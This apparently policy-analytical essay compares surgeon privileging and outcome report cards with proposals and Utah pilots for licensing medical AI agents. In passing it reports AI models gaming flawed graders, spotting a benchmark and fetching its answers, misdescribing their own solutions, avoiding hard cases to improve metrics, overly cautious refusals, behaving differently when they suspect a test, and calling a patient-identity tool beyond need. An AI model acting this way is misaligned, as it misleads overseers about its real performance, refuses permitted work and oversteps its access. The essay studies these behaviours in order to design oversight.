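In 1989, New York became the first US state to require public reporting of heart surgery results. Supporters of these report cards cite the improvement that followed. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the risk-adjusted death rate after coronary bypass surgery fell from 4.17% to 2.45% by 1992, and providers improved whether they started with good results or bad ones.

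Critics suspect that some surgeons protected their published results by refusing high-risk patients. In one survey, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky patient with a torn aorta. The state did not publish results for aortic repairs. Several studies have also found that high-risk patients were less likely to have blocked arteries treated in states with mandatory reporting.

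Surgeons can lower their published death rate by refusing the sickest patients, even when this causes more deaths. Suppose 1,000 people need heart surgery. For 900 of them, the operation carries a 2% risk of death. For the other 100, the risk is 20% with the operation and 40% without it. If the surgeons operate on everyone, 38 people die and the published rate is 3.8%. If they turn away the sickest 100, the rate falls to 2%, but 58 people die, 40 of them without an operation.

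Perfect risk adjustment would remove the incentive to refuse patients, because a surgeon who accepted the sickest 100 would be expected to lose 20 of them. Real models can underestimate the risk to such patients, and *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that cardiologists who realize this will be anxious to avoid them. New York's figures were risk-adjusted, so refusals could have lowered them only to the extent that the adjustment underestimated how sick the refused patients were.

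Studies of overall patient outcomes don't settle the dispute. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes work by Dranove and colleagues on Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which found statistically marginal evidence that average mortality rose after report cards. The review also covers a reporting program in Cleveland, where mortality fell, but no faster than in the rest of the state. A before-and-after comparison like New York's can't rule out that the death rate would have fallen anyway. It is also unclear whether report cards help patients choose a surgeon. *Professional autonomy and surveillance*, a British case study, cites evidence that patients generally don't use such figures.

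Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood, are a useful test because so many of them die. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* found that in states that published results, these patients were less likely to receive a mechanical pump and more likely to die in the hospital. But among those whose shock followed a heart attack, the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. Some places have stopped counting heart attack patients with shock in their published figures, and doctors there seem to have become less reluctant to treat them.

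The evidence makes it likely that some surgeons avoid risky patients when their results are public, but not that public report cards cause more deaths than they prevent. A hospital's own scorecards are confidential, which may weaken the incentive to avoid these patients. But they can contribute to the loss of a privilege, and many surgeons in the 2025 survey on focused reviews (FPPE) said they avoided complex cases.

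### An agent that hands off hard cases

An AI agent can improve its record in a similar way by refusing difficult requests or passing them to a person. It can do this without intending to, for example if a developer instructs it to refer anything unusual or trains the model with a penalty for mistakes but none for refusals.

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent receives 1,000 requests. It gets 1% of the 900 routine ones wrong and 20% of the 100 complicated ones, such as those involving an interpreter and several linked appointments. An update then makes it send 80 of the complicated requests to a clerk, who gets 5% of them wrong.

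| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in requests the agent handled | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 13 of 920 (1.4%) |
| Errors in complicated requests it handled | 20 of 100 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Complicated requests handed off | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Errors in all requests, including the clerk's | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 17 of 1,000 (1.7%) |

The agent's error rate has halved, although it is no better at any kind of request. Patients still benefit in this example because the clerk makes fewer mistakes than the agent. But suppose the extra work overwhelms the clerk, who then gets 30% of the referred requests wrong. The total rises to 37 errors, more than before the update, while the agent's error rate stays at 1.4%.

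A hospital that tracks only the agent's errors would see the same improvement in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs to know how often the agent hands off each type of request and what happens to the patient afterward. It should classify requests by what the patient asked for, because a label the agent assigns, such as "too complex," would hide the problem. Someone also needs to read a sample of the handed-off requests to see how many the agent could have handled safely. Refusals without a referral need particular attention because the patient may give up.

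Hand-offs between models can also distort an agent's record. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reports that Anthropic diverts a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions from Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. The purpose is to prevent misuse, but a count of Fable's biology errors would leave those questions out.

### Better scores without better work

Doctors can improve some indicators through paperwork alone. For example, a doctor can meet a deadline for signing notes by writing shorter ones. Recording more diagnoses can also improve a risk-adjusted score. Suppose a surgeon has had ten complications when the risk model predicted eight. If the surgeon begins recording every patient's diabetes and kidney disease, the model may predict ten, and the surgeon's result becomes average without any change in the operations. The fuller records may be more accurate, in which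 case the old score was unfair. They may also be exaggerated, and a reviewer could find out only by checking the diagnoses against test results.

*Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* warns that doctors may concentrate, consciously or not, on whatever the reports measure and neglect the rest, but it doesn't estimate how often they do. There is less evidence on this behavior than on doctors refusing patients.

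For AI models, the problem can begin in training. Developers often have a grader score a model's attempts, then adjust the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader has a flaw, training can reward the model for exploiting it. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that the model meets the scoring rule but not its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws slightly more often when they reasoned more, though the size of the effect varied considerably between models.

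A model can also give correct answers on a test without finding them the way the test intends. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers. Those answers would count as correct but would not show that the model could find the information for a real user.

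A low rate of detected cheating can mislead in the same way. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 exploit weak graders about equally often, although Fable 5.2 at first looked much more honest. It took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on peralice's full benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task whose scoring had known flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them, and it had also misdescribed some of its earlier solutions.

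A hospital scheduling agent rewarded for closing requests quickly might close some that it hasn't resolved. The hospital could catch this with a measure that isn't used in the reward, such as how many patients call again within a week.

### Sampling real work without notice

A hospital can avoid some of these distortions by grading a random sample of ordinary work. If a reviewer picks 20 of last month's charts after the patients have gone home, the surgeon can't have taken special care over those 20. Staff can take special care during a Joint Commission inspection because they know when the inspectors have arrived. The sensors in São Paulo left less opportunity for this because they ran all the time.

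This is easier with an AI agent, because software can record every job. The sampled jobs are real requests, so the hospital sees how the agent behaves with actual patients, even if it behaves differently in tests. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between its safety tests and real use for this reason. If the hospital samples from all incoming requests, including those the agent refused or handed off, it can also see whether the agent is avoiding hard cases.

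However, random sampling does not correct for a bad grader. A grader that misses omissions in test notes will also miss them in real ones. Chart reviewers still depend on what the surgeon wrote down, and surgeons know when a proctor is watching them operate.

Models can also mistake real work for a test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models read transcripts of real coding sessions, and about half of their answers classified the sessions as tests. Being asked may have made the models more suspicious. But if an agent like QwQ decided a real patient was part of a simulation, it might carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. A random sample would include such cases only in proportion to how often they happened.

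Rare situations are a problem for the same reason. If one request in 10,000 comes from a patient describing a medical emergency to the scheduling agent, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. The hospital could search its records for such requests and grade all of them, but only after real emergencies had occurred. To learn beforehand how the agent responds, it would have to invent some, and the agent might recognize them as tests.

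## What has been proposed and tried for licensing medical AI?

A hospital deciding on a surgeon's privileges can rely on the surgeon's residency, board certification and state license. Medical AI has no equivalent credentials. Its main legal route in the United States is clearance by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks.

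Since 2025, several groups have proposed licensing AI systems much as states license clinicians. None of these schemes is in use. Utah lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe under temporary agreements with the state rather than licenses.

### Examinations, residencies and renewals

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that medical device rules suit tools with one fixed purpose but fit language models poorly, because these can address almost any medical question. In their scheme, an AI system would first have to pass a technical test of each intended skill. It would then work under supervision at accredited health systems, a stage they compare to residency. Its license would list the functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence.

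Their scheme also has a counterpart to clinical privileges. According to a table published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a hospital's AI committee would decide which of the licensed functions the system could perform there. The committee would monitor local results and could revoke a privilege or switch the system off if those results fell below a threshold. A system licensed to read both chest X-rays and mammograms might therefore be allowed to read only chest X-rays at a particular hospital.

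Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar plan in *JAMA* in April 2026 for AI systems that work with little or no supervision. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. The AI would have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. Clinicians would then review its cases at the clinic until it had treated a set number of patients adequately. Its first license might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe on its own.

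Bakul Patel and David Blumenthal proposed a looser version in *JAMA Health Forum*, which Craven (2026) summarizes in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*. They also want examinations, a supervised period and repeated certification, but they call their plan an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. Patel directs digital health strategy and regulation at Google, which develops medical AI. Morrell and colleagues had earlier based their model on nurse practitioners, who in many states can practice only under an agreement with a physician.

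The table compares these plans with a model state bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Patel and Blumenthal | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Skill tests, then a supervised pilot | Medical examinations, then supervised cases | Certification examinations, then supervision | Insurance, a bond and a medical director, then a two-year provisional license |
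| Scope | Listed functions, patients and level of independence; local privileges | Defined tasks in one setting | Left open | License class and level of independence |
| Renewal | Updated tests every year, plus clinical results | Every one or two years | Periodic certification | Annual performance reports |
| Discipline | Probation, required fixes, suspension, revocation | Federal office would certify; details left open | Loss of certification | Fines, restriction, suspension, revocation |
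| Who decides | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new office in the federal health department | The FDA or a new public-private board | A state licensing director |

The examinations are probably the weakest part of these plans. A licensing examination samples a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because people who can answer its questions have usually learned much else too. That inference is less safe for a language model, which may answer examination questions better than most doctors and still mix up the speakers in a recorded visit. The supervised period tests the actual work, so most of the screening would have to happen then.

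Renewing licenses on a fixed schedule also suits software poorly. An annual test could miss changes like the three that made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, if the company fixed them before the test date. Bressman's and Bergman's groups both add ongoing monitoring, which might catch such changes, but in the published outlines an update doesn't trigger a new review.

Bressman's group would improve on the system for doctors by making its database of disciplined AI systems, and the plans for correcting them, open to the public, unlike the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). A public list would also let other hospitals quickly learn of faults in products they use.

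### A model bill for the states

*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), from the Cicero Institute, is the most detailed proposal and the friendliest to developers. It would create a new kind of licensed health care provider and license the company that operates the AI, not the software. The *Clinical AI Services Act* is a nearly identical draft from ALEC, an association of state legislators and businesses that circulates model bills. An ALEC draft becomes the association's official policy only after votes by a task force and the legislators on its board.

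Under the Cicero bill, every new company would start with a provisional license of at least two years, unless the state's licensing director approved an early upgrade. During that time, the director could limit how many patients the system treated, where, and for which conditions, and could require physicians to review a set number of cases. To get a full license, the company would have to show that its system performed at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician in the same specialty. The director would publish the tests and could suspend a license if later data showed drift or worse safety results.

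Other clauses favor approval. If the director did not decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 if it needed a research ethics review, the company would automatically receive a temporary provisional license just by swearing that it met the minimum requirements. This license would last up to 90 days, or until the director decided. A surgeon can also start work on temporary privileges, but somebody at the hospital must decide to grant them.

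The limits on places and patient numbers would also have broad exceptions. A company could treat any consenting patient outside those limits if a physician attested that the patient lived in an area short of doctors, had several chronic illnesses or could not see a suitable clinician in time. The first exception alone would cover much of the rural United States. These patients may gain the most from a new service, but many are also sicker and have no doctor nearby to notice a mistake.

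The bill would make it harder to restrict AI than to permit it. A general rule that materially narrowed what licensed systems could do would need votes from two-thirds of a nine-member board and written findings of a risk to patients. Only four of the nine members would have to be clinicians. The bill's sponsors present this as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors, and *Patrick v. Burget* showed that doctors sometimes do. But the supermajority requirement would also apply to restrictions that had nothing to do with competition.

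The bill would require a company to keep an unalterable copy of every version of its system, including the system's instructions, for two years so that investigators could rerun a patient's case. However, it exempts parts the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, and many medical agents run on such models. In those cases, the company could produce the instructions but not the model that followed them, so an investigator might get a different answer from the one the patient received.

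### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can temporarily relax state rules for one company's AI product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. Such an arrangement is often called a regulatory sandbox, and the state stresses that it is not an endorsement.

The best-documented agreement is between Utah and Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025. Under the agreement, the state licensing division promises not to take action over the AI's renewals as long as the company follows its plan.

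To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national prescription network. The AI then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that the prescription came from an AI.

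The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 drugs it can renew, from vitamin C to blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The permission covers all of them as one bundle, like a hospital's "core privileges".

Supervision loosens in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
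- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterward.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyzes the referred cases every quarter and the whole system every year.

This resembles a hospital's focused review (FPPE) of a new privilege. But 250 patients across 192 drugs averages about 1.3 patients per drug, so physicians could finish the first phase without reviewing any renewals of some drugs. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz described a stricter rule to Fortune (2026), with a physician reviewing the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, but the signed agreement gives only the overall figure.

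Doctronic's agreement starts each new phase after a set number of patients. It names many measures for the phases, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a human, but sets no pass mark for any of them. By contrast, a surgeon who completes ten proctored operations must also satisfy the department that the operations went well. The state can still end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

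That power is much simpler than a hospital's. If the company breaks its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The company gets no hearing before impartial peers and no appeal to a governing board. A surgeon needs those protections because losing a privilege can end a career. A company can lose money, but the state promised it only 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. The company must request the extension at least 30 days before the first term ends, and the agreement lists no results that would entitle it to one.

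### Early results

Doctronic's service went live in January 2026. About three months later, the state said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its page on the pilot, that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This was reassuring but weak evidence, because a medical practitioner was still authorizing every prescription and should have stopped any dangerous recommendation.

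In its early reports, the company rated the disagreements between the AI and the physicians as posing at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and thought it overly cautious in the rest.

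The 97% is too high because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the extra review could only raise the rate of agreement. If second physicians had also examined some of the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to a few. The 91% may be too low, since physicians who review the same case often disagree with each other. All the reviewers worked with Doctronic, and the state has since begun an independent review.

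Before the pilot, the company had promoted a much higher figure, telling Fortune that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone. It measures agreement on treatment plans for new complaints, not renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the visits.

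Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found many of its refusals too cautious. Patients would wait less for drugs they need. But the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians reviewed, and the additional approvals would be for the less certain cases it used to refuse. The agreement doesn't require the company to return to an earlier phase after such a change.

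Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. By then the company was describing the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, although the agreement calls for all cases to be reviewed.

### Acne treatment and the rule of three

In October 2026, Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

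Choosing a treatment requires more judgment than renewing one, because no clinician has already made the diagnosis. But wrongly prescribing an acne cream will usually do less harm than wrongly prescribing a blood thinner, so Utah is probably not taking on more risk per patient. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists two further pilots, with Legion Health and August AI.

How much could 100 good prescriptions establish? Suppose physicians find no errors in the first n cases. If the AI's true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

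(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without an error, one can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

| Cases without an error | Stage of a pilot, counting one case per patient | 95% upper limit | Errors this would allow in 10,000 cases |
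|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | Doctronic's first phase | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla's second stage | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic's second phase | 0.24% | 24 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. They also assume no errors, and a single error in the first 100 cases would raise the limit from 3% to 4.7%. Doctronic's physicians objected to 9% of its recommended renewals, so for that pilot the rule could apply only to something rarer, such as serious harm.

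A clean record is least informative about rare dangers. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it will make none with the first 500. Later sampling may also be slow to find the mistake. If a service renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month and physicians checked 5% of them, they would review 100 a month and find a one-in-1,000 mistake about once every ten months.

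The limit also applies only to patients like those in the sample. If 20 of Nolla's first 500 patients have eczema as well as acne, a perfect record with those 20 is compatible with an error rate of up to 14% in patients with eczema. The limit also applies only to the version of the model that physicians reviewed. If the company changes the model after the 300th patient, only the 200 cases since then are direct evidence about the new version, and the limit goes back up to 1.5%.

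Reviewing a case afterward gives as much statistical evidence as reviewing it beforehand, but the patient may already have used the treatment. Switching to reviewing cases afterward once 100 patients have been treated is therefore easier to defend for acne creams than it would be for heart drugs. If an error could be fatal, a state might reasonably want an error-rate limit well below 3% before it gave up the chance to stop a prescription.

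### Who sets the standard?

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. In a letter of April 20, 2026, the board objected to this and called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief. It pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and said that it consults specialists in the relevant field. The pilot continued, and the state and the board set up a joint working group.

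The board's complaint was partly about being left out, but it was also practical. Doctronic had promised in its plan to share its results with the board, which would have trouble judging them well if it had no part in choosing the measures.

Bressman told Penn LDI that he accepted state pilots as one response to the inaction of Congress and the FDA, but warned that states should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms." Doctronic largely wrote its own terms. The phases, the measures and the rules for referring patients all come from its proposal, which the state vetted and then attached to the agreement. This may explain why the measures have no pass marks.

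The state can reply that nobody knew the right pass marks in 2025, and that a small, closely watched pilot is a way to find them. This is a fair defense of the first agreement, but it weakens with each new one, because by then the state has data it can use to set a standard.

Bressman and Bergman fear that each state will set its own rules. Bergman wants a federal office to certify clinical competence, with states deciding matters such as supervision and insurance coverage. A federal standard would save developers from repeating tests in every state. But a state can start and stop a pilot in months, whereas the federal plans depend on Congress passing a law.

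### Who answers for a mistake?

A surgeon who injures a patient can be sued and can lose privileges or a license. An AI system has no money or career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. For this reason, the advocacy group Public Citizen, which supported the call to suspend the Doctronic pilot, objects to terms such as "AI doctor", which it says suggest professional duties that no software has.

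Under the Doctronic agreement, each prescription renewal names a clinician as the prescriber, but the state promises not to discipline that clinician merely for lending their name to the AI's decision. This is fair to a clinician who never saw the patient. It also weakens accountability, because the named prescriber does not answer to the licensing board for the prescription.

The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, noticed that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm from its products, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but that insurance helps less if the terms would block a patient's claim.

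Mello also objected that little was known about the system's performance, that the state had no plan for an independent evaluation, and that patients who renew a prescription without a visit miss the preventive care they might have received at one. She still thought the pilot deserved analysis rather than outright dismissal.

Utah seems to have learned from some of this criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. It also requires Nolla to submit its terms of service to the state before launch and provides for outside auditors whom the state has vetted. These improvements on the first agreement came within a year, which supports the argument that short terms let a regulator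 correct its own mistakes.

The licensing proposals divide liability differently. Bressman's group would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable when the AI has a restricted license or does riskier work, and the developer liable when it works more independently. This assigns liability to whoever has control, since a clinician can't prevent a mistake in a case they never see. The Cicero bill would require malpractice insurance but cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except for gross negligence or worse. The cap would reduce patients' protection when the least is known about the system and they are most likely to need it.

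### The case for treating AI as a device

A developer could instead go through the FDA, whose device rules already cover updates. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will require. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan needs another review.

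This deals with changes to an AI more directly than a license renewed every year or two. It also requires the manufacturer to define a successful update before making it, whereas Doctronic's agreement doesn't define success for its phases in advance.

Bressman's group, Patel and Blumenthal all reply that the approach suits products with a narrow purpose. Nobody can test every conversation that a general medical AI might have, and such a system may combine one company's model with another's training and a third's software, so it is unclear who the manufacturer is. Bergman adds that the risk depends on where and how a clinic uses a model, so a central review of the model cannot determine it. He cites a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic, which performed worse on hospitals' own patients than Epic had reported.

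These arguments against relying on device rules alone are strong for an AI that can take any patient's history and work through any problem, but weaker for the systems Utah has approved. Renewing drugs from a fixed list and choosing among a few acne creams are both defined tasks. For such products, a regulator could require both local monitoring and an FDA-style plan for updates, and the Cicero bill offers a separate class of license for AI that the FDA has cleared.

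Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal and state law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Utah can set aside its own rules but not federal ones, so its pilots depend on the FDA keeping to that position. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would expressly allow AI systems to prescribe without a human's approval.

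### Must a physician check every decision?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organization, holds that medical decisions should, with few exceptions, have a qualified human "in the loop." By this it means a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI and can override it. The policy appears in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, a resolution that a member submitted to the AMA's medical staff section in April 2026.

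The resolution would recommend that hospital medical staffs hold regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. This would add AI to the peer review that hospitals already do. Reviewing every such patient would be difficult, because a hospital where AI contributed to the care of 500 patients a week would need almost 17 hours of meetings a week to spend two minutes on each.

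Chevon Rariy, a physician who advises the FDA on digital health, told Craven that it is unrealistic to ask overstretched clinicians to audit everything an AI produces. Rariy still wants human oversight, but thinks it must come with continuous testing of the system. Bergman goes further, arguing that AI which only assists doctors can never make up a shortage of tens of thousands of them, because each doctor can supervise only so much. In his view, only systems that handle some care on their own would add capacity.

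The clinic saves little of a physician's time if the physician has to read the patient's answers and repeat the AI's reasoning for every renewal. Only glancing at the recommendation before signing is faster but adds little safety, and a physician may well start doing this after approving several hundred correct renewals in a row.

Doctronic's results suggest that physician review still finds possible problems, since the first physician objected to 9% of the recommended renewals. But in most of those cases, the second physician sided with the AI. A rule requiring a physician's approval would have delayed many renewals that another physician considered fine, and patients who run out of a blood-pressure drug can come to harm while they wait. Neither physician was satisfied with about 3% of the recommended renewals. The case for keeping physician review depends largely on how dangerous those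 renewals were, which the published percentages don't show.

The AMA's members and the companies that sell medical AI both have an interest in how much physicians supervise it. Staged supervision is a compromise between them that requires a physician's approval at first and relaxes the requirement as evidence accumulates. Utah's program and the licensing plans both include some form of it. It works only if someone can tighten supervision again when the evidence gets worse. Utah's office can do this, but neither a fixed error rate nor a change of model automatically returns Doctronic's AI to full review.

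## Which features of privileging would work for AI agents?

Privileging rules suit doctors for reasons that may not apply to AI agents. Each feature has to be checked separately to see why it works for doctors and whether that reason holds for agents.

### Permission by task, with local evidence

Hospitals grant privileges by task because a surgeon who is good at one operation may be bad at another. The limits hold because other people enforce them, as administrators did when they stopped Christopher Duntsch from opening a patient's skull. AI agents are also better at some tasks than others, and people can enforce their limits too. An agent can't call a tool that nobody connected, so software can enforce limits more reliably than an operating-room roster can.

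Skill at one task is probably an even weaker guide to skill at another for AI than for surgeons. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) describe a clinical AI's competence along eight dimensions, including the patient's condition, the care setting and the AI's authority. These produce billions of combinations, and the researchers argue that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success in another. This is a good argument against approving a wide bundle of tasks after testing a few of them, though taken literally it would rule out approving anything, because new patients always differ a little from earlier ones.

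Permission to use a tool can also be broader than the task requires. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five models clinical questions they could answer without knowing who the patient was, and a tool that revealed the patient's identity. Three models used the tool anyway, in 11% to 38% of trials. Under the strictest written policy, the range was still 1% to 7%. Most of the requests were worded to tempt the models, so ordinary use would probably produce lower rates. A hospital could avoid the problem by not connecting the identity tool for those tasks.

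Hospitals want local evidence about a surgeon because results depend partly on the team and the equipment. An agent's results also depend on the hospital's records, tools and patients. Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite analyses of AI in radiology in which fewer than 6% of the models tested on outside data kept their original performance. One advantage of agents over surgeons is that two hospitals can run exactly the same version, so the second could use the first one's evidence and concentrate on testing the agent with local records and patients.

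### Reviews of new permissions, and minimum caseloads

Proctoring works because an expert sees how the surgeon operates, and because the surgeon who passes is the same person the next day. Software can log every step an agent takes, so a reviewer who reads the log can see even more of its work. Under the strictest policy in Lee's experiment, 48% to 93% of the calls to the identity tool left no trace of the patient's identity in the final answer, so a physician who read only the answers would have missed them. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, warns that later steps can turn an early error into a coherent but wrong result. Reviewers therefore need to check what passes from one step to the next.

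After an agent passes a focused review (FPPE), an update can replace the system that the physicians reviewed, so the process needs a rule for when to repeat the review.

The rule for agents should require a minimum amount of recent evidence instead of a minimum caseload. A minimum caseload can't preserve an agent's skill, but a hospital that has seen an agent handle only five renewals of a drug in a year still knows little about its current work with that drug. A surgeon with too few cases must do more or give up the privilege. For an agent, the hospital can run several hundred test cases in an afternoon, although the model may recognize them as tests.

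### Triggers and expiry dates

Triggers based on data could work much better for a busy agent than for a surgeon, who has far fewer cases, provided somebody grades the agent's work correctly. However, the scope of a focused review must change. A focused review of a surgeon should affect only the privilege in question, but an agent's permissions often depend on the same model and instructions, so a fault in how it uses one permission is a reason to test the others.

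A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone justifies renewing it, which is equally useful for agents. But an interval of two or three years is tolerable for doctors only because most of them change slowly, and an agent can change overnight. Agents therefore need reviews when they change, with the expiry date only as a backup.

Shorter intervals help only if each review is large enough. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) describes a registry whose policy calls for re-evaluating every agent every seven days. In the initial evaluation, each agent received five prompts. Five perfect answers are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%, so repeating a test this small every week would mainly catch agents that had stopped working altogether.

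### Peers, registers and hearings

A good peer reviewer knows the work and makes different mistakes from the person under review. An agent's closest peer is another model, which may make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues had two models check the identity lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed. When DeepSeek checked its own proposals, it wrongly allowed 0.9% of the unnecessary lookups and wrongly blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly allowed none and wrongly blocked 0.6%. Claude may have done better because it was a different model, or simply because it was a stronger one. Clinicians know the work and make different mistakes from an AI agent, but they don't have time to review everything, so they would have to set the standard and check samples while AI judges reviewed the rest.

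A register of adverse actions works only if hospitals can identify a doctor who moves between them. A vendor can rename an agent or replace its model, so each entry would need to identify the version, instructions and tools. Such a register could be more useful than the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), because the same fault may affect every hospital that uses the product. Bressman's group wants its register to be public, which is easier to justify when no individual's career is at risk. Revocations also need to spread quickly. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a shared registry of agents, includes plans to measure how quickly a revocation reaches the systems that reuse an agent, and whether outdated copies of the registry lead to unsafe reuse.

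The right to a hearing protects surgeons' careers from mistaken or biased reviewers. An agent's vendor has only money at stake, but it should be able to correct errors in the review because it may know that a log is incomplete or that the hospital connected a tool incorrectly. The hospital can suspend the agent first and hear the vendor afterward.

| Feature | Condition it depends on | Does it hold for agents? | Verdict |
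|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by task | Skill varies by task; others enforce limits | Yes | Transfers |
| Local evidence | Results depend on the setting | Yes | Transfers |
| Data that trigger review | Enough correctly graded cases | More cases, but grading is hard | Transfers with changes: test related permissions too |
| Close review of new permissions | Whoever passes stays the same | Only until an update | Transfers with changes: repeat after updates |
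| Expiry by default | Someone must justify renewal; change is slow | Only the need for justification | Transfers with changes: add reviews after changes |
| Shared register | A stable identity | Only if entries specify versions | Transfers with changes: list the whole configuration |
| Right of reply | A career at stake; possibly biased reviewers | Only the vendor has something to lose | Transfers with changes: suspend first |
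| Low-volume rule | Skill fades without practice | No | Does not transfer: require recent evidence instead |
| Review by peers | Experts who make different mistakes | Other models may share mistakes | Does not transfer: use clinicians, helped by different models |

### What a surgeon has to lose

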